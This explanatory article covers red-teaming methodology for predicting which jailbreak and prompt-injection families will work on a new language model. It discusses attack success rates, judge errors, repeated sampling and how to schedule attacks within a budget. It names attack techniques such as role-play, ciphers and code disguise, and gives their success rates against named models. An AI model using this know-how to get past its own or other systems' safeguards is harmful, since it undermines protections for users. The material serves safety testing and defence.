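# Predicting a language model's weaknesses from attack results on other models

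## What is a vulnerability profile, and why infer one from other models?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of writing to give it a broad range of abilities, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse requests that could lead to harm. The training to refuse, usually called safety training, doesn't always work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the success rate of attacks on such safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high.

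Safety testers therefore attack models and record which attacks work on each one. These records show a model's vulnerability profile, which is the kinds of attack that tend to succeed against it and how often each kind does. For example, one model may be vulnerable mostly to role-play and another to requests written in a cipher. Fully testing a new model takes many queries, so some testers try to predict its profile from results they already have for other models.

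### Models, deployed systems and attacks

Most people use language models through products. The deployed system is the model and everything the product's builder adds to it: a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), tools such as web search, filters on inputs and outputs, and settings such as how randomly the model chooses words. One model often underlies many products. The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that a weakness in the model can affect all of them, and that each product can add weaknesses of its own, for example by exposing private data.

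A jailbreak is a message a user writes to try to get around the restrictions on a model's output. A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions of the application's developer. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants that text in a web page, document or other source the system reads while working for someone else. According to NIST, many of these weaknesses exist because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. A system's attack surface is the part of its input through which hostile text can arrive, and it is larger for a system that reads web pages than for a plain chatbot.

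Testers sort attacks into families that share a general technique. According to NIST, hand-written jailbreaks work for two main reasons. Some, such as role-play, exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a harmful request into a form that the model can understand but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. A developer may have dealt with one of these problems and neglected the other, which is a reason to expect different attacks to work on different models.

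### From single results to a profile

The basic measurement is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the system prompt and other settings as part of the system under attack, so a model with a new system prompt is, strictly speaking, a new target. An ASR of 20% means little unless the reader knows the set of attacks, the number of attempts and the judge.

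An attack-results matrix collects these rates, with one row per model and one column per attack or attack family. In the invented example below, models A to E have been fully tested, and model F is new.

| Model | Role-play | Encoded text | Build-up over several messages | Injection through a tool's output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
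| C | 10% | 65% | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| D | 20% | 55% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| E | 5% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| F | ? | 60% | ? | ? | ? |

A vulnerability profile is a row of this table. The first four models have the same average, but a tester who began with role-play would break A quickly and make slow progress on C. One simple way to compare two rows is to average the absolute differences across the four columns. By this measure, A and B are 10 points apart, as are C and D, while A and C are 40 points apart. We can reasonably treat A and B as one profile class, a group of models that share a profile for practical purposes, and C and D as another. E is more than 20 points from every other model, so it needs its own class. The forecaster's task is to fill in F's row, where almost every cell is empty.

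Models with similar rows can still be vulnerable to different prompts. When a tester takes an attack found on one model and tries it on another, the first is the source model and the second is the target model. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source that also succeed, unchanged, on the target. Suppose a tester tries the same 100 encoded prompts once each on C and D, and 65 work on C and 55 on D. Between 20 and 55 prompts must have worked on both, so the transfer rate from C to D could be anywhere from 31% to 85%. A tester can use the profile to choose which family of attacks to try, but not to predict which prompts in that family will work.

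Real matrices are similarly uneven. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran up to 20 attacks against each of 11 models. Four of the attacks need access to a model's internals, which is unavailable for six of the models, so 24 cells of the matrix could not be filled. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an average ASR of 11% across the other 16 attacks, but 68% on one that disguises the request as code. The same attack was the most successful against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were weakest against a different attack, which breaks up and conceals the request. Hong and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish vulnerability profiles alongside the averages.

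Systems that use tools show a similar pattern. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models against 20 types of attack. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with outside tools. Their overall attack success rates were fairly close, between 30% and 48%, but ten of the 13 resisted some attack types strongly and failed badly on others. One type, which forges the identity attached to a message, succeeded every time on all 13 models. Its success on a fourteenth model is easy to predict, but it doesn't help distinguish one class of profile from another.

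### Identity, kinship and behaviour

A tester can fill in F's row by identifying F as a model that has already been tested. If F is model C under another name, or C inside another company's product, the tester can copy C's row. This is the most direct inference when the identification is right, but working out which model is behind a product is a research problem. Even with a correct identification, C's row records results from an earlier test, and F may run with a different system prompt and filters.

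A tester can also rely on kinship, which is a looser basis for prediction. If F comes from the same vendor or model family as A, the tester assumes that it shares A's weaknesses. This method is easy to apply because the vendor's name is usually public. It is also plausible, since vendors may reuse data and training methods from one model to the next. The results of Zong and colleagues show it both working and failing within one company. On web-search tasks, attacks succeeded 13% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 15% against its GPT-4.1, so either rate would have predicted the other well. Both would have underestimated the 38% rate against GPT-5. On browser tasks, GPT-4.1's rate of 47% would have overestimated GPT-5's, which was 20%.

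The third ground is behaviour. The tester sends F a small number of probes, queries meant to classify a model or estimate its susceptibility, and looks for the tested models that respond most like it, regardless of vendor. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tried this on 82 models from 24 providers. One of its baselines was the average of the same provider's other models.

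The grounds for inference can disagree, and the forecast then depends on which one the tester trusts. If F comes from A's vendor, a tester relying on kinship would predict A's row for F (60%, 10%, 50% and 20%) and start with role-play. But F has already shown an ASR of 60% on encoded text, where A has 10%. That result makes F look like C and D, whose average row is 15%, 60%, 25% and 40%. One measured column is weak evidence about the other three, but it is enough to cast doubt on the kinship forecast.

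### The cost of testing everything

Forecasting a model's weaknesses is useful because testing for them directly takes so many queries. Helm and colleagues' full test has 2,622 attack prompts, so running it once on their 82 models takes about 215,000 queries, and a judge must then assess every reply. When they gave a single small model 100 different system prompts, its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. A result under one system prompt is therefore a poor guide to results under others, but testing all 82 models with 100 system prompts each would take more than 21 million queries. New model versions and attacks also keep appearing, and NIST warns that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities only at a particular moment.

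Short, single-message attacks cost less than one might expect from these numbers. Helm and colleagues made about 1.5 million queries for roughly $1,000 in another part of their work, on transferring defences between models. Forecasts probably save more when each attempt takes many queries or steps. Hong and colleagues recorded about 59 queries per harmful request for attacks that use the model's internals to search for a working prompt, compared with one for the simplest attacks. Zong and colleagues ran 245 test cases three times each on 13 models, a total of 9,555 runs, and each run allowed the agent up to 20 rounds of reasoning and tool use. Results for older models often exist already, and reusing them costs little.

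### Ordering tests and skipping them

A tester can use a forecast to decide which attacks to try first. Using the forecast from C and D, the tester would try encoded text on F first, then injection through a tool's output, and role-play last. If the forecast is wrong and F is weak against role-play, the tester will find out later than necessary, or not at all if the budget runs out first.

A tester can also use a forecast to decide which tests to skip. If F had looked like E, with its 5% on both role-play and encoded text, the tester might have skipped those two families. If the forecast were wrong, nobody would run the test that would expose the error, and the system would reach users with a weakness recorded as absent. Predicting that a model resists an attack when it is vulnerable to it is called a false-safe error.

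The two decisions also need different amounts of evidence. To order the families sensibly, a tester needs only a forecast that ranks them roughly right, and ten attempts in each are usually enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 10%. To skip a family, the tester needs to know that its rate is very low in absolute terms, which ten failed attempts cannot establish. A tester would need about 300 attempts in a row without a success to be 95% confident that the ASR is no higher than 1%. Even 1% may be too high, because attackers can try repeatedly, and a hundred independent attempts at that rate give a 63% chance of at least one success.

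A low average can also hide a weakness to a particular attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an average ASR of 4.7% across the sixteen attacks that Hong and colleagues ran on it, and most of the attacks that rewrite a request in a fixed way had almost no effect. But an automated search that keeps revising its prompts reached 41.8%. A tester who had tried only the fixed rewritings could have reported that the model was nearly immune.

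European regulation lets companies skip some tests of a new model on grounds of its similarity to another. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) that applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code must normally bring in independent outside evaluators in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on record as acceptable. The exemption concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than jailbreak profiles, but the reasoning is the same and the conditions are strict.

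The company must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well. A tester who knows another vendor's model only through its replies would have trouble meeting this condition. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. It must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do everything it had skipped.

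## How trustworthy are the attack records on which profiles are built?

An ASR depends on the tester's choices as well as the model, so a forecaster who overlooks those choices will mistake differences in testing for differences between models. Changing the judge, the number of attempts, the model's settings, the effort behind each attack or the selection of attacks can change the rate by tens of percentage points for the same model.

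Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately. They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

### The judge

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, instructed to check whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing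 it is. The table gives average success rates over the three models for four of the attacks.

| Attack type | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated refinement by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the least successful under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses didn't refuse, but they gave no harmful help. The difference between not refusing and giving harmful help also matters when testers compare generations of Google's Gemma models.

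The choice of judge would change which attacks are tested first. On Vicuna, translation scores 100% and persuasion 92% under keyword matching, but translation scores 6% and persuasion 100% under the Qwen3 judge. The Qwen3 judge may be wrong about persuasion, because the same model also wrote the persuasive prompts. The row for nested fiction shows that it isn't always the stricter of the two language-based judges. Deciding which judge is wrong requires human labels.

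*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of responses. One set has 400 responses from four models under five attacks, with three people labelling each response. The other has 330 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and leaves out plain refusals, so the remaining cases are harder to judge. Five of the judges are procedures for a general language model to follow, and Mu ran all five on the same model so that only the procedures differed. The sixth, HarmBench, is a trained classifier.

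The most accurate judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT, whose instructions Nguyen and colleagues gave to Qwen3, agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. The group that proposed JADES built one of the datasets and the group that proposed another judge built the other, but JADES was the most accurate on both.

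High agreement can still hide many errors. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set. But only 73 of those 330 responses were real successes, so a judge that called everything a failure would have agreed with people on 78%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged about 85 responses, of which about 55 were real successes, and missed another 18. Its ASR of 26% is close to the true 22% because the errors partly cancel. A vulnerability profile built on these verdicts could still be usable, since it needs only the rate, but a transfer rate would be unreliable because it depends on which prompts worked.

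*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found automatic judges much less reliable. It used 6,642 human labels for responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing. HarmBench agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, but its accuracy in this study fell as low as 45% for one model and attack.

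Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of responses. The Munich and Montreal researchers kept only responses that had already been judged harmful, which removed the refusals that any judge gets right. Their accuracy figures are therefore too low for an ordinary attack record. The figures are more relevant to attacks that generate thousands of responses and keep whichever one the judge flags, since every extra response is another chance for a false positive.

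False positives matter most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) found that most of the jailbreaks reported by its string-matching scorer were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. By its estimate, such scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a scorer would report about 330 successes, 285 of them false. Even JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts in Mu's first set. At that rate, it would give a completely resistant model an ASR of about 6%.

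These false alarms mostly waste a tester's time. A judge that misses real successes is more dangerous, because it can produce a false-safe error. A tester who relied on the trained classifier's 0% success rate for nested fiction would skip an attack that the Qwen3 judge counted as successful in 37% of attempts.

Using one judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The expected ASR is

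measured rate = (true positive rate × true ASR) + (false positive rate × (1 − true ASR)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one model, the judge detects 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives a measured ASR of 60%. Judge errors can also differ between models in practice. In earlier work they cite, judges often classified a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare on other models.

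### Attempts and temperature

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95^10). Many papers report the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, and also call it an ASR. The per-attempt and at-least-once rates can differ widely for the same test. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives both for the older Opus 4.8, which faced 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 7% of attempts, but succeeded at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios.

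Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison gave two attack methods unequal numbers of attempts. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival. Its own method sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the rival got one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study of those requests had scored 88% on the same model.

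Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing how many attempts each was allowed. Under the original settings, rewriting the request got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%, while nested fiction got a single response and scored 32%. When they cut rewriting to one search and gave nested fiction five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. A tester choosing the higher-scoring attack would therefore pick a different one under each setup. The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer responses from that of fewer starting points, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

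Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, affects how much repetition helps. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2-7B once, no response counted as successful under any of the three judges. They then sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Every request got at least one successful response under keyword matching, compared with 80% of requests under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. In a rough check by hand, the figure was 42%.

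Chouldechova and colleagues show why a test with one response per request can miss the effect of temperature. In their experiments on Llama 2, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the success rate for the best of 49 responses climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperature made some requests less likely to succeed, but gave others a small chance where they had almost none. These changes roughly cancel in the average for single responses, but the small chances add up over many attempts.

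The formula for independent attempts also assumes that every request is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose two attack families each succeed in 5% of single attempts. In the first, every attempt has a 5% chance of success on any request, so ten attempts per request succeed on about 40% of requests. In the second, the attack always works on one request in 20 and never works on the rest, so ten attempts per request succeed on 5%.

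Published results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Anthropic's card shows a proportionally wider gap for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, where the rate rose from 3.1% at one attempt to 20% within 15, compared with the 38% that independent attempts would have given.

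*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as varying between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), with α estimated from the data. For example, if α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the unbroken requests still unbroken. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts to within about two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The paper also reports that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success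 rate than a rival attack at one attempt, but a higher one by 15 attempts.

### The effort behind an attack

Most attacks have settings, such as how many examples the prompt includes or how many times another model may revise it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model an invented cipher. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, the average setting on 16% and the worst on none. All 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on only 17% of requests, but 43% succeeded under at least one setting.

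A profile that lists "encoded text" at 81% may therefore describe the same model as one that lists it at 16%. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best rate, the average rate and the share of requests that at least one setting broke. They also tested an attack in which another model revises the prompt. With its strongest template, it succeeded on 24% of requests to Mistral-7B after one round and 69% after three.

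An attacker may also adapt to the model under test. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance, and adds tests with an automated attacker that learns from its results. This attacker trained on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the newest ones. In coding tasks, it succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of the difference comes from attacks tailored to that model.

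### Small samples

Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is 5.8%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The usual error bar, based on a normal approximation, would have zero width here, wrongly suggesting certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

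The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester decided in advance to make 50. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to audit detectors of AI-written text, warns that prompts with a common origin can violate the independence assumption. For example, ten rewordings of each of five requests would give a tester less information than 50 unrelated requests.

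Chance also affects the distance between profiles. If two identical models have a true ASR of 30% on every attack, and a tester tries each attack 50 times on each model, their measured rates will differ by about 7 points on average. With 50 attempts per cell, the 10-point gap between models A and B in the first section's invented table would be weak evidence that they differ at all, but the 40-point gap between A and C would be hard to explain by chance.

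### Which attacks enter the record

People tend to save the attacks that worked. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each on a model. A hundred are strong, with a 50% chance of success, and 900 are weak, with a 1% chance. About 59 will succeed, 50 strong and nine weak, for an attack success rate of 5.9%. If the tester saves only those 59, the saved record has a success rate of 100%. If the tester runs them again on the same model, about 25 will work, or 43%. The saved prompts are stronger on average than the original 1,000, but some succeeded the first time by luck.

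Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Prompts that succeeded on one model exploit that model's weaknesses, so that model tends to look weaker than models that played no part in the selection. Testers face this problem when they take attacks from public contests such as the prompt-injection competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compares models on an external prompt-injection benchmark but marks the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because competitors had attacked that model when producing the benchmark's prompts.

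The supposedly harmful requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. The set's creators had based it on AI companies' usage policies, but it included a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A model that answers the other nine gets a high ASR in the political-activities column without having a weakness.

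### Pooling results from different papers

A tester who builds a large attack-results matrix by copying rates from many papers could mix rates scored by different judges. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, Vicuna's rates under keyword matching and under the Qwen3 judge are about 43 points apart, averaged over the eight attacks. Vicuna and Llama 2 are only 37 points apart when the Qwen3 judge scores both. If one paper reported Vicuna's keyword-matching rates and another reported its Qwen3 rates, a program that grouped the matrix's rows by similarity could put Vicuna in two profile classes.

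Results from a single company can be just as hard to combine. VentureBeat observed in June 2026 that Anthropic's prompt-injection figures for Opus 4.8 vary by an order of magnitude with the type of task. In the later Opus 5 card, attackers succeeded in 7% of attempts in coding and 31.5% in web browsing. But the coding tests used an automated attacker that had 200 attempts per scenario, while the browsing tests used professional testers who had ten, so the gap may reflect the attackers as much as the type of task.

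Both the tests and the system under test can change. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that updated evaluations explain why results for older models on several safety tests differ from its earlier figures. The prompt-injection results for Fable 5.1 also include cases in which a safety filter passes the request to Opus 4.8, which answers instead, so a forecaster who recorded them under Fable 5.1 would be recording the combined performance of two models and a filter.

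Comparisons are safest within one study, between models that faced the same attack with the same budget and judge. Comparing different attacks on one model is harder, even within a study. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, nested fiction got one response per request, translation got four, and rewriting could generate up to 25. The resulting profile therefore partly reflects how many chances each attack had.

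If the original responses were saved, a tester can remove some of these differences by scoring them all with one judge and checking that judge against human labels for each model. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting success at several budgets and sending unmodified requests as many times as the attack, to separate the effect of the attack from that of repetition. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten responses to every attack prompt and kept both the average and the highest harmfulness score, so a later user can tell an attack that works reliably from one that worked once in ten tries. If only published percentages are available, a forecaster can still compare models within each study and check whether the same differences appear in other studies.

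## How do past success rates become a forecast for a new model?

The simplest forecast for a new model is the average success rate of each attack family over all the models already tested. A tester who has sorted those models into profile classes can average over one class instead. The invented table in the first section gives these averages:

| Models averaged | Role-play | Encoded text | Build-up over several messages | Injection through a tool's output |
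|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 29% | 31% | 30% | 38% |
| A and B | 55% | 15% | 45% | 25% |
| C and D | 15% | 60% | 25% | 40% |

The overall averages are nearly equal because A and B are weak where C and D are strong, so they are little help in deciding where to start. The class averages differ much more, but they help only if the new model belongs to the class, and using the wrong class can give a worse forecast than using the overall average. If F resembles A and has an ASR of 60% on role-play, for example, the overall average would be 31 points too low, and the average for C and D would be 45 points too low.

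Any average also depends on which models the tester happens to have. If the tester added four more versions of A with identical rows to the matrix, the overall average for role-play would rise from 29% to 43%, although the tester would have learned nothing about other vendors' models. Averaging within each vendor first, and then across vendors, reduces this effect.

Averages require no queries to the new model, so any method that uses queries should beat them. Besides the same-provider average, Helm and colleagues used the average of all 50 models in their training data as a baseline for forecasting a model's overall ASR. With five probes, every method that used the new model's responses beat this average, even the plain success rate over those probes, which ignores all other models.

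### How far to lean on the group

Once a tester has tried a few attacks on the new model, the forecast can combine those results with the group average. Bob Carpenter's 2016 tutorial for the statistical software Stan compares three ways to treat a group. Complete pooling assumes that all members are the same, and no pooling assumes that they are unrelated. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives the group average more weight when the members are more alike.

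The tutorial estimates the hit rates of 18 baseball players from their first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season, then checks the estimates against the rest of the season. The best player got a hit in 40% of those early turns and the worst in 16%. Partial pooling moves these estimates to 32% and 22%. By the tutorial's figures, the players' own early rates differed from their later rates by 5.9 percentage points on average, the partially pooled estimates by 3.4 and the group average by 3.1. The group average was very hard to improve on because these players were so alike, whereas language models usually differ much more.

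A tester can set the amount of pooling with a Beta distribution, the family of curves that Feng and colleagues used for differences between requests. Here it describes how the true ASR varies between the models in a class. If the class has an average ASR of m and a standard deviation of s (the typical distance of a model from the average, called the spread below), the class average carries as much weight as n attempts on the new model, where

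n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

After some real attempts on the new model, the forecast is

(n × m + successes) / (n + attempts).

If a class has an average success rate of 30% and a spread of about 14 points, n is about ten, so the tester starts as if the new model had already faced ten attempts, three of them successful. If ten real attempts then all fail, the forecast falls to 3/20, or 15%. If the spread is instead under 5 points, n is about 100, and the same ten failures lower the forecast only to 30/110, or 27%. It would take 100 failures in a row to reach 15%.

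The second tester is right to adjust the forecast so little if the new model really belongs to such a uniform class. If it doesn't, new results correct the forecast too slowly. This is most dangerous when the class looks safe. If the class average is 2%, again weighted as 100 attempts, and five of the first ten attempts on the new model succeed, the formula still gives a forecast of only 6%.

The formula goes wrong here because it treats the class label as certain. If the label were right, five or more successes in ten attempts would have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance, so the results are much stronger evidence that the label is wrong than that the rate is 6%. A tester can allow for this in advance by giving the label, say, a 5% chance of being wrong and treating every ASR from 0% to 100% as equally likely in that case. The forecast then starts at 4.4% instead of 2%, and five successes in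 ten raise it to about 50%.

Estimating the spread is also difficult. If testers had tried an attack only ten times on each model, identical models with a true ASR of 30% would show a spread of about 14 points by chance. Putting that figure into the formula would give the class average far too little weight. A full statistical model like the one in the Stan tutorial separates chance from real differences, but it needs many group members to do so precisely. Even with 18 players, the tutorial's estimate of how many turns at bat the group was worth ranged from about 25 to more than 200.

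Profile classes are often much smaller than that. C and D have rates of 10% and 20% on role-play, which would make their average worth roughly 25 attempts, but two models are too few to estimate a spread reliably. If the tester grouped C and D because their rows looked alike, their spread is also small partly because of that choice, and the next model to receive the label may differ from them more than they differ from each other. Until the class has more members, it is safer to use a wider spread from the whole matrix.

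### garak and its reference models

The open-source scanner garak runs large sets of attacks against a model and scores the results relative to those of a reference set of models. According to *Calibration*, a page in garak's documentation, the developers run each test on this "bag" of models and store the average pass rate (one minus the ASR) and its standard deviation. They choose recent models of varied sizes, with no more than two from any provider. They prefer models with downloadable weights because these are the easiest to test, so the bag may be a poor guide to large vendors' closed models.

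A forecaster needs these stored figures for partial pooling. The table below converts three entries in garak's May 2025 calibration data into success rates and applies the formula for n.

| Type of test | Average ASR | Spread between models | Worth of the average, in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a résumé | 31% | 12 points | 13 |
| Jailbreak prompts collected from the internet | 62% | 20 points | 5 |
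| Variants of one well-known role-play jailbreak | 59% | 46 points | 0.1 |

The role-play jailbreak works nearly every time on some models and almost never on others, so its average of 59% describes hardly any of them. For this attack, a single attempt on the new model should outweigh the whole reference set. For the hidden instructions, the tester would need about 13 attempts before the new model's own results counted as much as the reference set. Using the same prior strength for every attack family would therefore be wrong for at least some of them.

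The judge affects these averages too. In the same data, one set of jailbreak prompts never succeeded on any reference model according to one of garak's detectors, but succeeded 33% of the time according to another.

To score a new model, garak subtracts the reference models' average pass rate from the new model's and divides by their standard deviation. The result is a Z-score, where 0 is average and anything over +1 counts as "much better than average". Because the score is relative, a model can score well despite a serious weakness if the reference models share it. On the jailbreaks collected from the internet, for example, a model that resisted 60% of attempts would score about +1.1, although 40% of the attempts succeeded. On the role-play jailbreak, the reference models vary so widely that a model that failed every time would score −0.9, which isn't low enough to count as "much worse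 than average".

According to garak's documentation, a model can have a good relative score and a poor absolute one. For the tests its developers consider most important, garak therefore flags a pass rate below 40% or a Z-score below −0.125. To compute an optional overall score, garak grades each test on both measures and keeps the worse grade (*Tier-Based Score Aggregation*). According to the same page, relying on this score instead of the full results is a security risk, and scores from different versions of garak are not comparable. A tester who stores garak scores in an attack-results matrix should keep the underlying pass rates, because the Z-scores change whenever the developers change the bag.

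### Ordering tests by forecast

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measured how much past success rates help a tester who can make only a few attempts. The researchers had 30 attacks and allowed up to five attempts on each harmful request, stopping at the first success. They ranked the attacks by their success rates on 50 other requests and compared this fixed order with a random one.

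| Model | First attempt succeeds, random order | First attempt succeeds, ranked order | Success within five, random order | Success within five, ranked order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 92% | 83% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18% | 59% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 36% | 19% | 77% |

Past success rates helped most within five attempts on GPT-5.2, where few of the attacks worked and trying them in random order usually missed the ones that did. But these rates appear to come from earlier tests of the same model, so the results show what a tester can gain from a very good forecast. A forecast based on other models would probably help less.

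In a second experiment, the record came from a different system. The researchers learned an order of attacks on GPT-5.2 without a safety filter, then kept that order after adding one. Success within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%, partly because the filter made the system safer and partly because it changed which attacks worked best. The old ranking's top attack dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh became the first. A tester who kept to the old order would have overestimated how much the filter helped.

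The researchers also tried updating the order during the test with Thompson sampling. This method keeps a Beta distribution for each attack, draws a random success rate from each, and tries the attacks in order of the rates drawn. An attack with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high rate and is tried again. The researchers counted the historical record as only five attempts and added one success and one failure as a neutral starting point. An attack with a recorded rate of 80% therefore started at 71% and would have fallen to 29% after ten failures.

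With the filter in place, Thompson sampling raised the success rate within five attempts from 19% to 25%. A language model reached 35% by ranking the attacks for each request, using descriptions of the attacks as well as the record and the results so far. Both rates were far below the 77% on the unfiltered model, though part of that gap must come from the filter's protection.

Updating also makes the tester less dependent on the record. On the unfiltered GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling without historical rates succeeded within five attempts on 64% of requests, compared with 78% with them. That 14-point gain from the record is much smaller than the 58 points it added for a tester who otherwise used a random order. Updating can hurt when the record is already right. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attempt succeeded on 86% of requests with Thompson sampling and 92% with the fixed order, because Thompson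 sampling sometimes tried attacks that were less likely to work.

### Records that confirm themselves

A tester who always starts with the highest-ranked attacks and stops at the first success gathers new results almost entirely on those attacks. If the tester adds these results to the record used for the next model, the estimated success rates of high-ranked attacks become more and more certain, while the estimates for low-ranked attacks stay as they were.

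Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the same problem mathematically for police patrols. In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, with probabilities proportional to their recorded crimes, and only crimes in the visited district are recorded. If both districts have the same true crime rate, the officer never learns this, and the long-run share of visits to each is random, with odds that depend on the starting record. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all visits eventually go to the second district. Adding residents' crime reports to the record weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

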